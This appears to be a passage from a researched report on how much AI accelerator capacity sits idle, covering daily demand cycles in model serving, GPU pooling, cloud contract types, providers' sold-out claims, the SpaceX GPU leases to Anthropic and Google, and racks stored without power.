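Other companies' records show larger swings, though most count requests instead of machines. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service over four months. Demand peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, with an especially large swing for a model that completes programmers' code. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host openly available models, found that demand was lowest at around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest at 3 to 4 p.m., followed by a smaller evening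 plateau.

*ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the busiest minute in a 24-hour Microsoft record had 1.7 times the day's average number of requests per minute. A fleet sized for that minute would be 41% idle on average if every request needed the same amount of computing. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the request rate at another service more than tripled between quiet and busy periods.

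Demand also changes over weeks and months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6.12 billion requests to Chutes, a platform that runs models for outside users, from April 2025 to April 2026. Traffic was lower overnight and on weekends. Daily volume peaked in late summer and fall, then declined into early 2026. A platform that still had enough GPUs for the fall peak would have had some to spare the next spring, even on a busy afternoon.

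The number of requests is only a rough guide to the number of chips needed. For one of Alibaba's models, the average prompt was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, and the average answer was 18% shorter. If requests tripled between midnight and the afternoon, the amount of text to generate would rise only about 2.5-fold. Services also save computing by reusing stored results for text they have already processed. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* reports that the share of input a service could reuse this way ranged from about 35% to 55% over the day.

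When demand is low at night, an operator can use more GPUs per request to answer faster, so some of the GPUs that users don't need may still appear to be in use. The operator could lend those GPUs to someone else, but its users would get slower answers.

Demand also swings over much shorter periods. In three five-minute periods from the Microsoft record, Gao and colleagues found that demand in the busiest second was between 1.58 and 4.22 times the average for its period. In a seven-day record from Azure, *DualScale* (2026) found that the request rate varied more from one fraction of a second to the next than from hour to hour.

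These bursts limit how many night-time GPUs an operator can lend. Gao and colleagues found that moving a GPU from other work back to serving users takes tens of seconds, mostly to reload the model and restart its software. Users wait in the meantime, and the burst may be over before the GPU is ready. The operator therefore has to keep some GPUs ready all night or accept slower answers during bursts.

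### Models that few people use

Some inference GPUs are mostly idle at every hour because they hold models that few people use. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined an hour of requests for 779 models on Alibaba's cloud service. The least-used 94% received 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of the service's 30,000 GPUs, or about 5,300. In slides on the project, Xiang and colleagues calculate that each of these GPUs handled 0.118 requests a second. They estimate that a GPU serving a single popular model can handle more than two a second.

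Pooling lets several models share a group of GPUs, and it works best when the models are busy at different times. In a three-week record of 89 Alibaba models, *C2CServe* (2026) found that one model's peak often coincided with another's idle period, so their combined demand was smoother than demand for each model alone.

Even rarely used models overlap a lot, because a model takes many seconds to write an answer. If M models each receive λ requests a second at random and take T seconds to answer one, the average number of models in use at any moment is

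M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In Alibaba's data, a typical rarely used model received a request about every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it. Of 100 such models, 46 or 47 would be in use at once. If each GPU had to finish an answer before switching models, the service could run only about two models per GPU.

Alibaba's pooling system, Aegaeon, switches a GPU from one model to another partway through an answer. A GPU can often produce a token in a few tens of milliseconds, while Alibaba's target is one every 100 milliseconds. The GPU can therefore generate a few tokens ahead for one user, then work on another model's answer while the first user receives the stored tokens. With ordinary software, a switch could take up to 27 seconds. Aegaeon cut this to under a second and ran up to seven models per GPU in tests.

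Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models with 213 GPUs instead of 1,192, a saving of 82%. Average GPU utilization rose to 48.1%, from between 13.3% and 33.9% on the GPUs measured before the change. Alibaba still keeps spare GPUs in the pool to cover peaks and faults.

Some of the saving may have come from removing duplicate copies of models or other reserves, rather than from sharing GPUs between models. Of the 47 models, 28 need one GPU each and 19 need four, so one copy of every model would fit on 104 GPUs. The original 1,192 must have included many such duplicates or reserves.

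If pooling saved 82% of the 5,300 GPUs that held rarely used models, it would free about 4,300, or 14% of the service's total. Unlike DeepSeek's spare GPUs, these would be available day and night. However, Alibaba would first have to extend the system to hundreds more models. It could then use the freed GPUs for popular models that sometimes run short of capacity, so an outsider with an urgent job couldn't count on getting any.

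### What prices and usage limits suggest

Most AI companies don't publish how many GPUs they use at each hour, but their prices and usage limits give some indirect evidence. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced batch processing at half the normal price for customers who could wait up to 24 hours. Any 24-hour period includes a night, so the provider can run these requests when it has free GPUs.

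The batch discount suggests that customers who are willing to wait are cheaper to serve, but it doesn't show how many GPUs are idle. Batch work is cheaper to run partly because the provider can process many requests together without worrying about how long each one takes. The discount could also remain after customers have sent enough batch work to keep the GPUs busy every night.

Microsoft has used its quiet hours in a similar way. In a week of records from November 2024, requests from people using its products followed the working day, while requests that could wait came at a lower, steady rate all week. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, simulated a system that forecast demand and ran both kinds of request on the same GPUs, and it used up to 25% fewer GPU-hours. They also report that Microsoft may at times offer a quarter of a region's model copies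 to outside customers on the same terms as spot jobs. The GPUs running those copies are not spare while customers are using them.

DeepSeek offered discounts at night, which could bring in new customers during quiet hours or persuade existing ones to wait until then. But a discount can make sense even without idle GPUs. DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 in a day if every user had paid R1's full price, more than six times the $87,072 cost of renting the GPUs. By that calculation, it could have cut R1's price by 75% and still covered the rent. Its actual revenue was lower because V3 cost less than R1 and the website and app were free.

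Anthropic's usage limits are better evidence of a daily peak. The company limits how much computing its subscribers can use in each five-hour session and each week. From March 13 to March 28, 2026, it doubled the session limit except from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The extra use didn't count toward weekly limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026).

Late that month, Anthropic also began counting use during those same peak hours more heavily toward the session limit for free, Pro and Max users. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, attributed the change to growing demand (TechRadar, *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*). He estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

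Peak hours made up 30 of the 168 hours in a week. The two changes suggest that Anthropic was short of capacity in those 30 hours and had more room in the other 138. Most users probably never reached the old limit, so doubling it would have increased total use by much less than half, and the changes therefore don't show that Anthropic had twice as much room. Anthropic may also have been willing to delay some of its own research to free capacity for the promotion.

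In May 2026, Anthropic stopped lowering usage limits at peak hours for Pro and Max users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes this and other increases to new computing deals, including the lease of the Colossus 1 data center. The peak-hour shortage had apparently eased, but the announcement doesn't show whether Anthropic had any idle GPUs then. Anthropic also doubled Claude Code's session limits the same day, which would have used some of the new capacity.

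### Have worldwide demand and AI agents evened out the day?

A service with users all over the world should have a smaller daily peak, because some of them are awake at any hour. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for AI models and found no pronounced daily cycle in the total, which they attribute to the platform's worldwide coverage. Requests still came in short bursts. In a typical hour, the busiest 5% of seconds carried at least about 9.5% of the requests, or at least about 1.9 times the average rate.

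Serving users worldwide doesn't always have this effect. Anthropic's peak hours were noon to 6 p.m. in London, when people are at work in both Europe and the eastern United States. Traffic on Chutes also peaked in the afternoon and evening, Greenwich time, and Nixon and colleagues found that its daily and weekly cycles persisted all year.

Even a provider with steady worldwide demand can have idle GPUs in one region and busy ones in another. It can balance the load by sending some requests to other regions, but Anthropic notes that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their computing done in their own region. A provider that can move most of its requests needs fewer GPUs in total and has fewer left over at night.

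AI agents could also even out demand. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and can keep working while its user is asleep. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two weeks of requests to an agent platform that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. About 36% of the platform's tasks started automatically, and these were spread fairly evenly over the day.

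The platform still had a strong daily cycle, with requests on weekday nights falling to 17.6% of their daytime level. Automatically started tasks usually had shorter prompts and answers than those people started. Few tasks continued into the night, since 99% of those people started ended within 25 minutes. Agents at other companies may run for much longer, but *RTP-LLM* (2026) found that requests to Alibaba's internal coding agent also rose in the daytime and fell late at night.

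GPU utilization on Ant Group's platform fell much less than requests did, from 74.8% in the daytime to 61.4% on weekday nights. The changes in requests and utilization may not be fully comparable, because the requests are a sample and the GPU readings cover the whole cluster. But if the sample is representative and the number of GPUs stayed the same, each hour of GPU activity served about a fifth as many requests at night as in the daytime.

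One likely reason is that a GPU generating text can look busy even with very few users, because it spends most of its time reading the model's parameters. If every request needed the same amount of work, the platform could in principle have served its night-time users with 17.6% of its GPUs and freed the other 82%.

In practice it would free fewer GPUs, because each model needs at least one copy in memory and the platform has to be ready for bursts. Agents also rely on stored results from earlier steps. The median request contained about 70,000 tokens of input, and the service could reuse stored results for 98% of it. If the operator moved an agent's work to a different GPU, it would have to transfer those results or process the whole text again.

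### What work fits into a few night hours?

A borrower loses part of the night to setup. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that switching an already loaded model copy from internal to outside use takes about a minute. Setting up a different model takes about 10 minutes if its files are in the same region and about two hours if they must come from another. In a six-hour night, the 10-minute setup takes 3% of the time and the two-hour setup takes a third. A regular borrower could avoid most of the two-hour setup by leaving its files in the region between nights.

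Work that can be split into many small, independent pieces is best suited to borrowed GPUs, because if the owner needs some back early, the borrower loses only the pieces running on them. Jaiswal and colleagues list summarizing documents, labeling data and running simulations among the tasks that can wait for hours.

Reinforcement learning also includes work of this kind, because a model's attempts at different tasks are largely independent. Gao and colleagues built ROSE, a system that runs these attempts on GPUs that are also serving users. It keeps the model being trained and the model serving users in each GPU's memory, so it doesn't have to reload either when a burst of user requests arrives, and it gives those requests priority. In tests with 16 to 64 serving GPUs, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of training GPUs alone, and the service still met its response-time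 targets. ROSE can use gaps in demand during the day as well as at night, but both models have to fit in memory together.

Large training runs are poorly suited to capacity that is free only at night. After a typical restart, Reflection's Beam run took about an hour to get back to full speed. A similar run that restarted every evening would spend about a sixth of each six-hour night below full speed. Even with no time lost to restarts, a job that needs 1,000 GPUs for ten full days would take 40 six-hour nights.

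A borrower who needs an answer by morning could still use several thousand GPUs for one night, if the work divides into small pieces and the owner agrees to postpone its own planned work. DeepSeek would have had to postpone research and training. Alibaba's departments already lend out night-time GPUs through Standby, and spot jobs use most of those hours.

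## How much accelerator capacity is already sold or held in reserve?

Alibaba's departments can lend each other idle GPUs because one company owns the cluster and sets the rules. On a public cloud, contracts determine who may use a machine. An idle GPU may still be reserved for a customer who has paid for it, and providers hold some machines back from sale. Finding spare accelerators therefore requires knowing what providers have sold, on what terms, and what they hold back.

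### Five ways to buy computing

The largest customers sign multi-year commitments. OpenAI, for example, agreed in February 2026 to buy another $100 billion of computing services from AWS over eight years (Observer, *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing*, 2026). A commitment can be for a set amount of spending, a number of machines or a whole building, and customers often sign before the provider has built the capacity.

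Smaller customers have four main ways to rent machines. A capacity reservation holds machines of a given type for a customer, who pays whether or not it uses them. A dated block, which AWS calls a Capacity Block, is a reservation with a start and end date, such as for a two-week training run. On-demand customers pay only while they have a machine, but the provider doesn't promise that one will be available. Spot customers rent leftover machines at a discount, but the provider can take them back at any time. AWS Fundamentals' *Spot Instances* lists an AWS discount of up to 90% and a two-minute warning before AWS takes a machine back.

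| Contract | What the customer buys | Who controls the machine while it is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year commitment | Spending or capacity over several years | The provider until delivery, then usually the customer |
| Capacity reservation | Machines held ready, used or not | The customer |
| Dated block | A group of GPUs between two dates | The customer between those dates |
| On-demand | A machine for as long as the customer keeps it | The customer until it gives the machine back |
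| Spot | A leftover machine at a discount | The customer, until the provider takes it back |

Blocks reserved for fixed dates can leave gaps between them. Suppose one customer's block of 512 GPUs ends on Tuesday night and the next customer's begins on Friday morning. The GPUs are unreserved for two days, but the provider can safely offer them only as spot capacity, because an on-demand customer might still be using them on Friday. A two-day job could use all 512, but a week-long job would have to move to other GPUs partway through.

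### Who can use a reserved machine that is idle?

Reserved machines sit idle during quiet hours, when a customer's work shrinks, and between software deployments, according to AWS's *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations*. Since November 2025, customers of EC2, AWS's virtual machine rental service, have been able to lend out reserved machines they temporarily don't need.

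AWS's *Amazon EC2 announces interruptible Capacity Reservations* (2025) describes how the owner of a reservation can make part of it interruptible, so that other teams in its organization can use those machines for work that tolerates interruptions, such as data analysis or machine learning training. The owner can reclaim the machines at any time, and AWS gives the borrower's programs two minutes' warning before shutting them down. Borrowers pay for the machines they use and the owner pays for the rest, according to AWS News' *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations* (2025).

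AWS suggests this arrangement to companies that design chips. A design team may reserve machines for the final checks before a chip goes to the factory and leave them idle overnight. Another team can run tests or train a model on them until the designers start their next shift. The arrangement resembles Alibaba's Standby system, which gives borrowers up to one minute to save their work.

The owner of reserved capacity decides who may borrow it. AWS's announcements describe lending within one organization, but its user guide, *Interruptible Capacity Reservations*, also mentions sharing with additional accounts, so one company might be able to lend to another. An outsider with an urgent job can't search for idle reserved machines and claim them, but would have to find out which companies had some and persuade each one to share.

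AWS charges the same for a reserved GPU whether it is busy or idle. A cloud can therefore be sold out while most of its capacity is idle, so Cast AI's average of 5% utilization is consistent with the providers' statements that they have nothing left to sell.

### What operators keep back

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that AWS doesn't sell all its capacity in advance and always leaves some for on-demand customers of EC2 and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models from Amazon and other developers. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that Jassy described this to investors as "a fair bit of capacity". Amazon has not given a figure.

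Most of that capacity is probably in use at any given time, because on-demand customers are running things on it. Only the gap between their current and peak demand is idle. If AWS kept 1,000 GPUs for on-demand use and customers were using 850 on an average afternoon, an outsider could rent the other 150. But those 150 are kept for other customers' peaks, so if the outsider rented them, the next company to need a GPU might not get one.

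Operators also need replacements for machines that fail. Spares made up about 5% of the servers in Lablup's training cluster, and 11% of the chips in Google's Ironwood design and Reflection's Beam run. At those rates, a site with 220,000 GPUs would keep between 10,000 and 24,000 of them as spares. Cloud providers may need a smaller share for customers who rent a few machines at a time, because one failure in those rentals doesn't stop thousands of other GPUs.

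A customer that leases a whole site may have to keep these spares itself. The spares are then both sold and held in reserve, so subtracting both sold GPUs and spares from the total would count some GPUs twice.

AWS has also been reducing unneeded slack. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, its chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, said that better power planning and server utilization had raised the usable work of its data centers by 750 megawatts a year. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* reports that a new method of placing virtual machines on servers cut fragmentation by 15%. The 750 megawatts is two and a half times the power of the Colossus 1 site that Anthropic leased, but the figure covers ordinary servers as well as accelerators. AWS can sell the capacity it recovers, so an outsider can get it only if no customer buys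 it first.

### Sold out through 2027

In a podcast released on October 23, 2026, Jassy said AWS had sold all of its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good part of it for 2028. According to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*, he was referring to "all the big chunks". A customer may therefore still be able to get eight GPUs from AWS but have to wait years for 10,000.

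On Amazon's earnings call six days later, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the new capacity almost as fast. That rate is about 6,200 accelerators a day. If each one were unused for a week before its first customer, about 43,000 would be unused at any time, though each for only that week.

Microsoft's position looks similar, though the evidence is less direct. Revenue at Azure, its cloud division, grew 48% in the quarter that ended in September 2026. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that a shortage of computing power has held the business back for years. Some capacity that Microsoft was renting from other companies arrived late that quarter. The analyst Dan Ives wrote of the results, "The capacity landed and demand filled it", in a note quoted in The Daily Upside's *Microsoft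 Remains the Adult in the AI Room*. He inferred this from revenue, which doesn't show whether customers were using what they paid for.

Google's cloud revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*. Google has also had to rent GPUs from SpaceX. The Next Web reports that Google called this bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for companies. Google is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so its need to rent more suggests that few of its own were free, at least of the kind it wanted.

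When Microsoft rents GPUs from a specialist such as CoreWeave or Nebius and then rents them to its own customers, both companies can count them as sold. Adding up each company's sold capacity would therefore count some GPUs two or even three times.

### Why a backlog doesn't measure occupancy

Reports of a shortage often cite a provider's backlog, which is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but the provider has not yet delivered. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* reported that AWS's backlog was $496 billion in July 2026. It had grown to about $580 billion by the fall, according to the Taiwanese news article *亞馬遜AI算力 幾乎被訂光* from 聯合新聞網. At its third-quarter rate, AWS would take more than three years to earn that much revenue, so very little of the backlog can be for machines that are running today's work.

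OpenAI's $100 billion deal would make up about 17% of the total if AWS had delivered none of it yet. Spread evenly over eight years, the deal comes to $12.5 billion a year, or 7% of AWS's current annual revenue. The services for the eighth year will probably run on chips that have not been designed yet.

Amazon says customers had reserved a significant part of Trainium4, the next version of its AI chip, about 18 months before the chip was due to be broadly available. Total commitments to buy Trainium capacity exceed $225 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud is nearly sold out through 2027*. The reserved Trainium4 chips count as neither used nor spare capacity in 2026 because they aren't in data centers yet.

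Contracted capacity can far exceed what has been built. For example, at most a tenth of the 10 gigawatts in two of Anthropic's agreements will exist by the end of 2026. Anthropic listed both agreements when it announced the SpaceX lease in May. The one with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt to be ready by the end of 2026, and the one with Google and Broadcom is for another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

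A backlog can also stop growing while use keeps rising. Between June and September 2026, Microsoft's backlog went from $678 billion to $677 billion, and the value of newly signed contracts was 12% lower than a year earlier. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) points out that Azure's growth rate still rose from 42% to 48%. Microsoft was delivering services about as fast as it signed new contracts. Its backlog also includes office software and other products that need few accelerators.

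### Is the shortage real?

Providers gain from saying they are sold out. Customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts, and investors are less likely to object to heavy spending. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Jassy has to persuade shareholders that customers will pay for what it builds. Executives of public companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but "largely sold out" is vague enough to cover many situations.

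Jassy's earlier forecasts underestimated the shortage. In February 2025 he expected the limits on AWS's growth, mainly the supply of chips and electricity, to ease in the second half of that year (BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon, like Microsoft, says it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2025)). In July 2026 he told investors that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year and probably not in 2027 either (CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). His record doesn't suggest that he habitually exaggerates shortages, but it is a reason to doubt anyone's forecast for 2028.

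AWS is adding equipment faster than it is adding revenue, which is one argument against a shortage. Observer reports that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $65 billion a year earlier, while its sales grew 35%. But much of that money pays for data centers that will open later, and Amazon attributes $20 billion of this year's spending to rising memory prices.

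Electric power is a better guide to how much AWS can run. Jassy expects AWS to double its power capacity from 2025 to the end of 2027, or about 41% growth a year. AWS's revenue grew 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AWS were opening many data centers it couldn't rent out, revenue would probably be growing much more slowly than power. The comparison is rough because revenue also depends on prices and how much software customers buy with their machines.

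Rents are harder for a seller to exaggerate. The rent on a given chip normally falls as it ages, because newer chips do more work for the same money. But in January 2026, AWS raised its prices for Capacity Blocks of high-end GPUs, Techstrong IT reported. In the fall, the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown forecast in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* that rents for SpaceX's computing would keep rising. Expensive memory makes new servers cost more, which may explain some of the increase. But a company with thousands of idle GPUs would already own the memory in them, so it could undercut its rivals. Rising rents suggest that few companies have that many idle GPUs, or that those that do prefer to keep them for themselves.

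AWS offers spot discounts of up to 90%, so it must have some machines that would otherwise earn nothing. But 90% is the maximum across every kind of machine it rents out, and the deepest discounts may be on old CPU servers. A large discount on one type of machine also doesn't show that AWS has many of them spare, or that a borrower could keep them for a whole day.

Customers also keep renting older chips. Amazon says Trainium2 has largely sold out, even though Trainium3 gives 30% to 40% more performance for the money. Trainium3 is also nearly fully subscribed, according to Amazon, and few customers would choose the older chip for new work if the newer one were easy to get. These are the seller's own figures, and some customers may stay with Trainium2 because they have already adapted their software to it.

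InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that practitioners discussing Jassy's remarks had trouble getting on-demand capacity at AWS, even for ordinary EC2 machines, and met similar limits at other providers. These accounts don't show how often requests fail, because people who got their machines at once have little reason to join such a discussion. A provider can also run out of one type of machine in one location while having plenty of another type elsewhere.

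The most convincing evidence comes from buyers, who gain nothing by exaggerating and have paid a lot for more capacity. Before its lease with SpaceX, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it shifted to usage-based pricing and tightened its usage limits, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month. Neither company would be likely to make such a deal if it could get enough suitable GPUs more cheaply elsewhere.

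GPUs can be hard to rent even while others sit unused. Some of Cast AI's customers hold on to spare GPUs because they doubt they could get them back, which leaves fewer for everyone else and makes that doubt more reasonable. If supply improved, those customers might all release their spare GPUs within a few months, and the shortage could end sooner than growth in actual use would suggest.

### Two leases from SpaceX

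The lease that SpaceX and Anthropic announced in May 2026 covers all of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic said it would have access within the month and that the capacity would directly benefit its paying subscribers.

The lease seems to have grown soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that the May agreement covers about 325,000 GPUs across SpaceX's Colossus data centers, for $1.25 billion a month. The extra 105,000 GPUs are presumably at other Colossus sites, because Anthropic's figure covers only Colossus 1.

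Anthropic has since committed to more. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $1.7 billion a month. Once SpaceX delivers everything in the contracts, Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Without a GPU count, we can't tell how much of the increase pays for more machines and how much for newer or more expensive ones.

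Google has also agreed to lease capacity from SpaceX. The lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and other components, at SpaceX facilities in Memphis and nearby Southaven, according to a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing reported by Memphis Flyer. Google is due to pay the full fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total. SpaceX has not disclosed which data center Google will use, according to tbreak, but it is unlikely to be Colossus 1, since Anthropic has all the capacity there.

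Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, many of them before they were available to anyone. SpaceX is bringing the servers into operation in stages, and Google pays less until they are all running. If SpaceX misses the deadline and a one-month grace period, Google can cancel or accept fewer GPUs at a lower fee. Tom's Hardware gives the deadline as September 30, 2027, but September 2026 would fit better with a full fee that starts in October 2026.

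By Fortune's figures, Anthropic pays about $3,850 per GPU each month, or $5.30 an hour, while Google pays about $8,360, or $11.50 an hour. SpaceX signed the two leases within weeks of each other, so the market rent can hardly have doubled in between. Google may be getting newer chips. A GB200 has about two and a half times the peak arithmetic rate of an H100, so even at Google's rent it could cost slightly less for the same amount of arithmetic. The prices also include servers, power and networking, which may differ between the sites.

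### How long do large idle blocks last?

Fortune describes the leases as a way for SpaceX to rent out unused capacity, but it is unclear how much of Colossus 1 was idle beforehand, or for how long. The idle share can't be calculated from xAI's reported MFU of 11%, because busy GPUs can also have a low MFU. SpaceX may also have moved its own work to other sites to make room for Anthropic. The case does show that a new user can take over more than 220,000 GPUs within about a month of announcing a deal, not counting the time spent on negotiations.

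Owners who decide to rent out their GPUs have a strong reason to do it quickly. At the average rent in Fortune's figures, leaving 220,000 GPUs unrented would cost SpaceX about $28 million a day in lost rent. There was also demand for them, because Anthropic was already short of capacity. In such conditions, a large block of GPUs is likely to be rented within weeks of coming onto the market.

An owner may take much longer to decide to rent. A company that bought GPUs for its own models might keep a partly idle site for months in case its researchers need it, or to avoid helping a competitor. Owners don't announce these idle months, and news reports cover the blocks that find a tenant, so idle periods look shorter than they are.

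Few companies can pay a billion dollars a month for computing. If the large AI developers all had enough capacity, a site the size of Colossus 1 might stay empty for a long time, or its owner might have to divide it among hundreds of smaller customers. The 2026 deals were made quickly because capacity was short that year, so their speed may not be typical.

Leased GPUs can come back onto the market. Anthropic can end its agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Google's lease has a similar clause, which Tom's Hardware says takes effect after December 31, 2027. But SpaceX would have three months to find another tenant, so the GPUs might never be idle. An outsider who wanted them would do better to negotiate during the notice period than to wait for the site to empty.

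A government with an urgent need in late 2026 would therefore probably find no unsold block of this size at the large providers, but it might find idle GPUs among those already leased. Anthropic's demand had a daily peak before it leased Colossus 1, and if that pattern continues, some of the site's GPUs may be lightly used at night. Anthropic, not SpaceX, would have to agree to lend them.

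## How many chips have been bought or installed but are not running?

Anthropic could take over Colossus 1 within a month because its GPUs were already in a building with power. Dark GPUs, which are in warehouses or at sites without enough electricity, can't run until somebody finds power for them.

### Amazon's racks

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal AWS emails from August. AWS expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion a month afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. Each rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet with 72 GPUs. AWS was keeping some of the equipment in warehouses because certain sites lacked the power to run it. Infobae adds that some sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity for them, and that at least one AWS team had no clear way to move its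 incoming racks into data centers.

Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware near where it will be installed is normal good practice, and it denied that it lacked an overall plan for the racks. It didn't disclose how much equipment was waiting. The dollar amounts are the value of deliveries that AWS expected, as Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out, so they don't show how many racks arrived or were in storage.

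The racks came through a new process called Early Rack Receipt, which lets AWS take ownership of a rack before it reaches the data center instead of when it arrives. Some of the racks in Amazon's warehouses might previously have waited with a manufacturer, so the emails may partly reflect a change in who owns waiting racks.

The technology critic Ed Zitron, in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, gives a price of $3 million for a GB200 rack, the previous model, which also has 72 GPUs. At that price, and at the maximum of 142 kilowatts that a GB300 rack can draw, the expected deliveries come to:

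| | August 2026 | Each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Racks | 1,670 | 1,000 |
| GPUs | 120,000 | 72,000 |
| Power at full load, without cooling | 237 MW | 142 MW |

A GB300 rack probably costs more than a GB200 rack, so the real numbers are probably somewhat lower. Even so, the August racks alone could need more than half the power of Colossus 1.

If all the deliveries had arrived and AWS had installed none of them by the end of November, about 336,000 GPUs would have been waiting. The real number is probably much lower, because AWS was installing about 186,000 accelerators of all kinds a month. The number in storage is the number arriving each month multiplied by the average wait in months, so with 72,000 GPUs arriving each month, an average wait of two months would keep 144,000 in storage.

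AWS and Nvidia also plan to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, or about 83,000 a month. AWS therefore seems to be buying GB300s about as fast as it expects to install Nvidia GPUs. If its new sites get power on schedule, the stock in the warehouses should stop growing. Each month of delay will add about 1,000 racks to it.

A stored rack could probably be running within weeks at a site that already had enough power, liquid cooling and networking. At a site without power, the wait depends on the local utility. According to Cleanview's *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers*, Amazon built nearly all its US capacity in Virginia, Oregon and Ohio until 2022, and then its utilities in all three states ran out of power within two years. Amazon is now developing most of its new capacity in other states. AWS's infrastructure chief told staff that projects in West Texas would take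 two to three years and Amazon would have to build housing there for plumbers and electricians.

Amazon has little reason to buy racks in 2026 for a site that opens in 2029, because the chips will be outdated by then, so most of the stored racks are probably meant for sites that should open much sooner. In an emergency, Amazon could also use them to replace older GPUs, which do less arithmetic for the same electricity. But it would first have to stop the work running on the older GPUs, and many older buildings lack the liquid cooling the new racks need.

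### How many GPUs are dark worldwide?

Microsoft has had the same problem as Amazon. In late 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company was short of power and of finished buildings near a power supply (Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025)). A shortage of powered space was still limiting Azure's growth in August 2026, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026).

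The best-known estimate for the whole industry is Zitron's. Infobae reports it as $200 billion to $300 billion of chips in storage or without power, which would be 4.8 to 7.2 million GPUs at $3 million a rack. Xataka's *Tras gastar cientos de miles de millones de dólares* explains that Zitron used technology companies' accounts to calculate that Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, had sold more than $560 billion of AI chips and equipment since early 2023. He judged that about half was not installed or had no power.

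Zitron has argued for years that the AI boom is a bubble, and he sells a newsletter on the subject. His argument is still worth testing, because chips and buildings arrive on different schedules. An AI data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, he told MacRumors (*Apple Will 'Watch Everything Burn' When AI Bubble Bursts*, 2026), while a company may have to order chips whenever it can get them.

#### Chips on their way to work

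Some chips will be out of use even if nobody hoards them. After Nvidia records a sale, the chips still have to be built into servers, shipped, installed and tested. When sales are growing fast, recent purchases make up a large part of everything ever sold. If sales double every D months and each chip takes L months to start work, the share of all chips sold that are not yet running is

1 − 2^(−L/D)

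The table applies this to $560 billion of hardware, on the assumption that sales double every year.

| Average time from sale to first use | Share not yet running | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | $31 billion |
| 3 months | 16% | $89 billion |
| 6 months | 29% | $164 billion |
| 12 months | 50% | $280 billion |

Zitron's range of $200 billion to $300 billion would require an average delay of about 8 to 13 months, which is long but possible given how late some buildings are. Even a three-month delay, which could be ordinary for large orders, would leave almost $90 billion of hardware unused. A large stock of inactive chips is therefore weak evidence that companies have bought more than they can install.

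Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's chips from sales, so its figures can include chips that have not yet been installed. When it estimates how many chips OpenAI can use, it allows for the time between Nvidia's sale of the chips and their availability, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

#### Comparing sales with power

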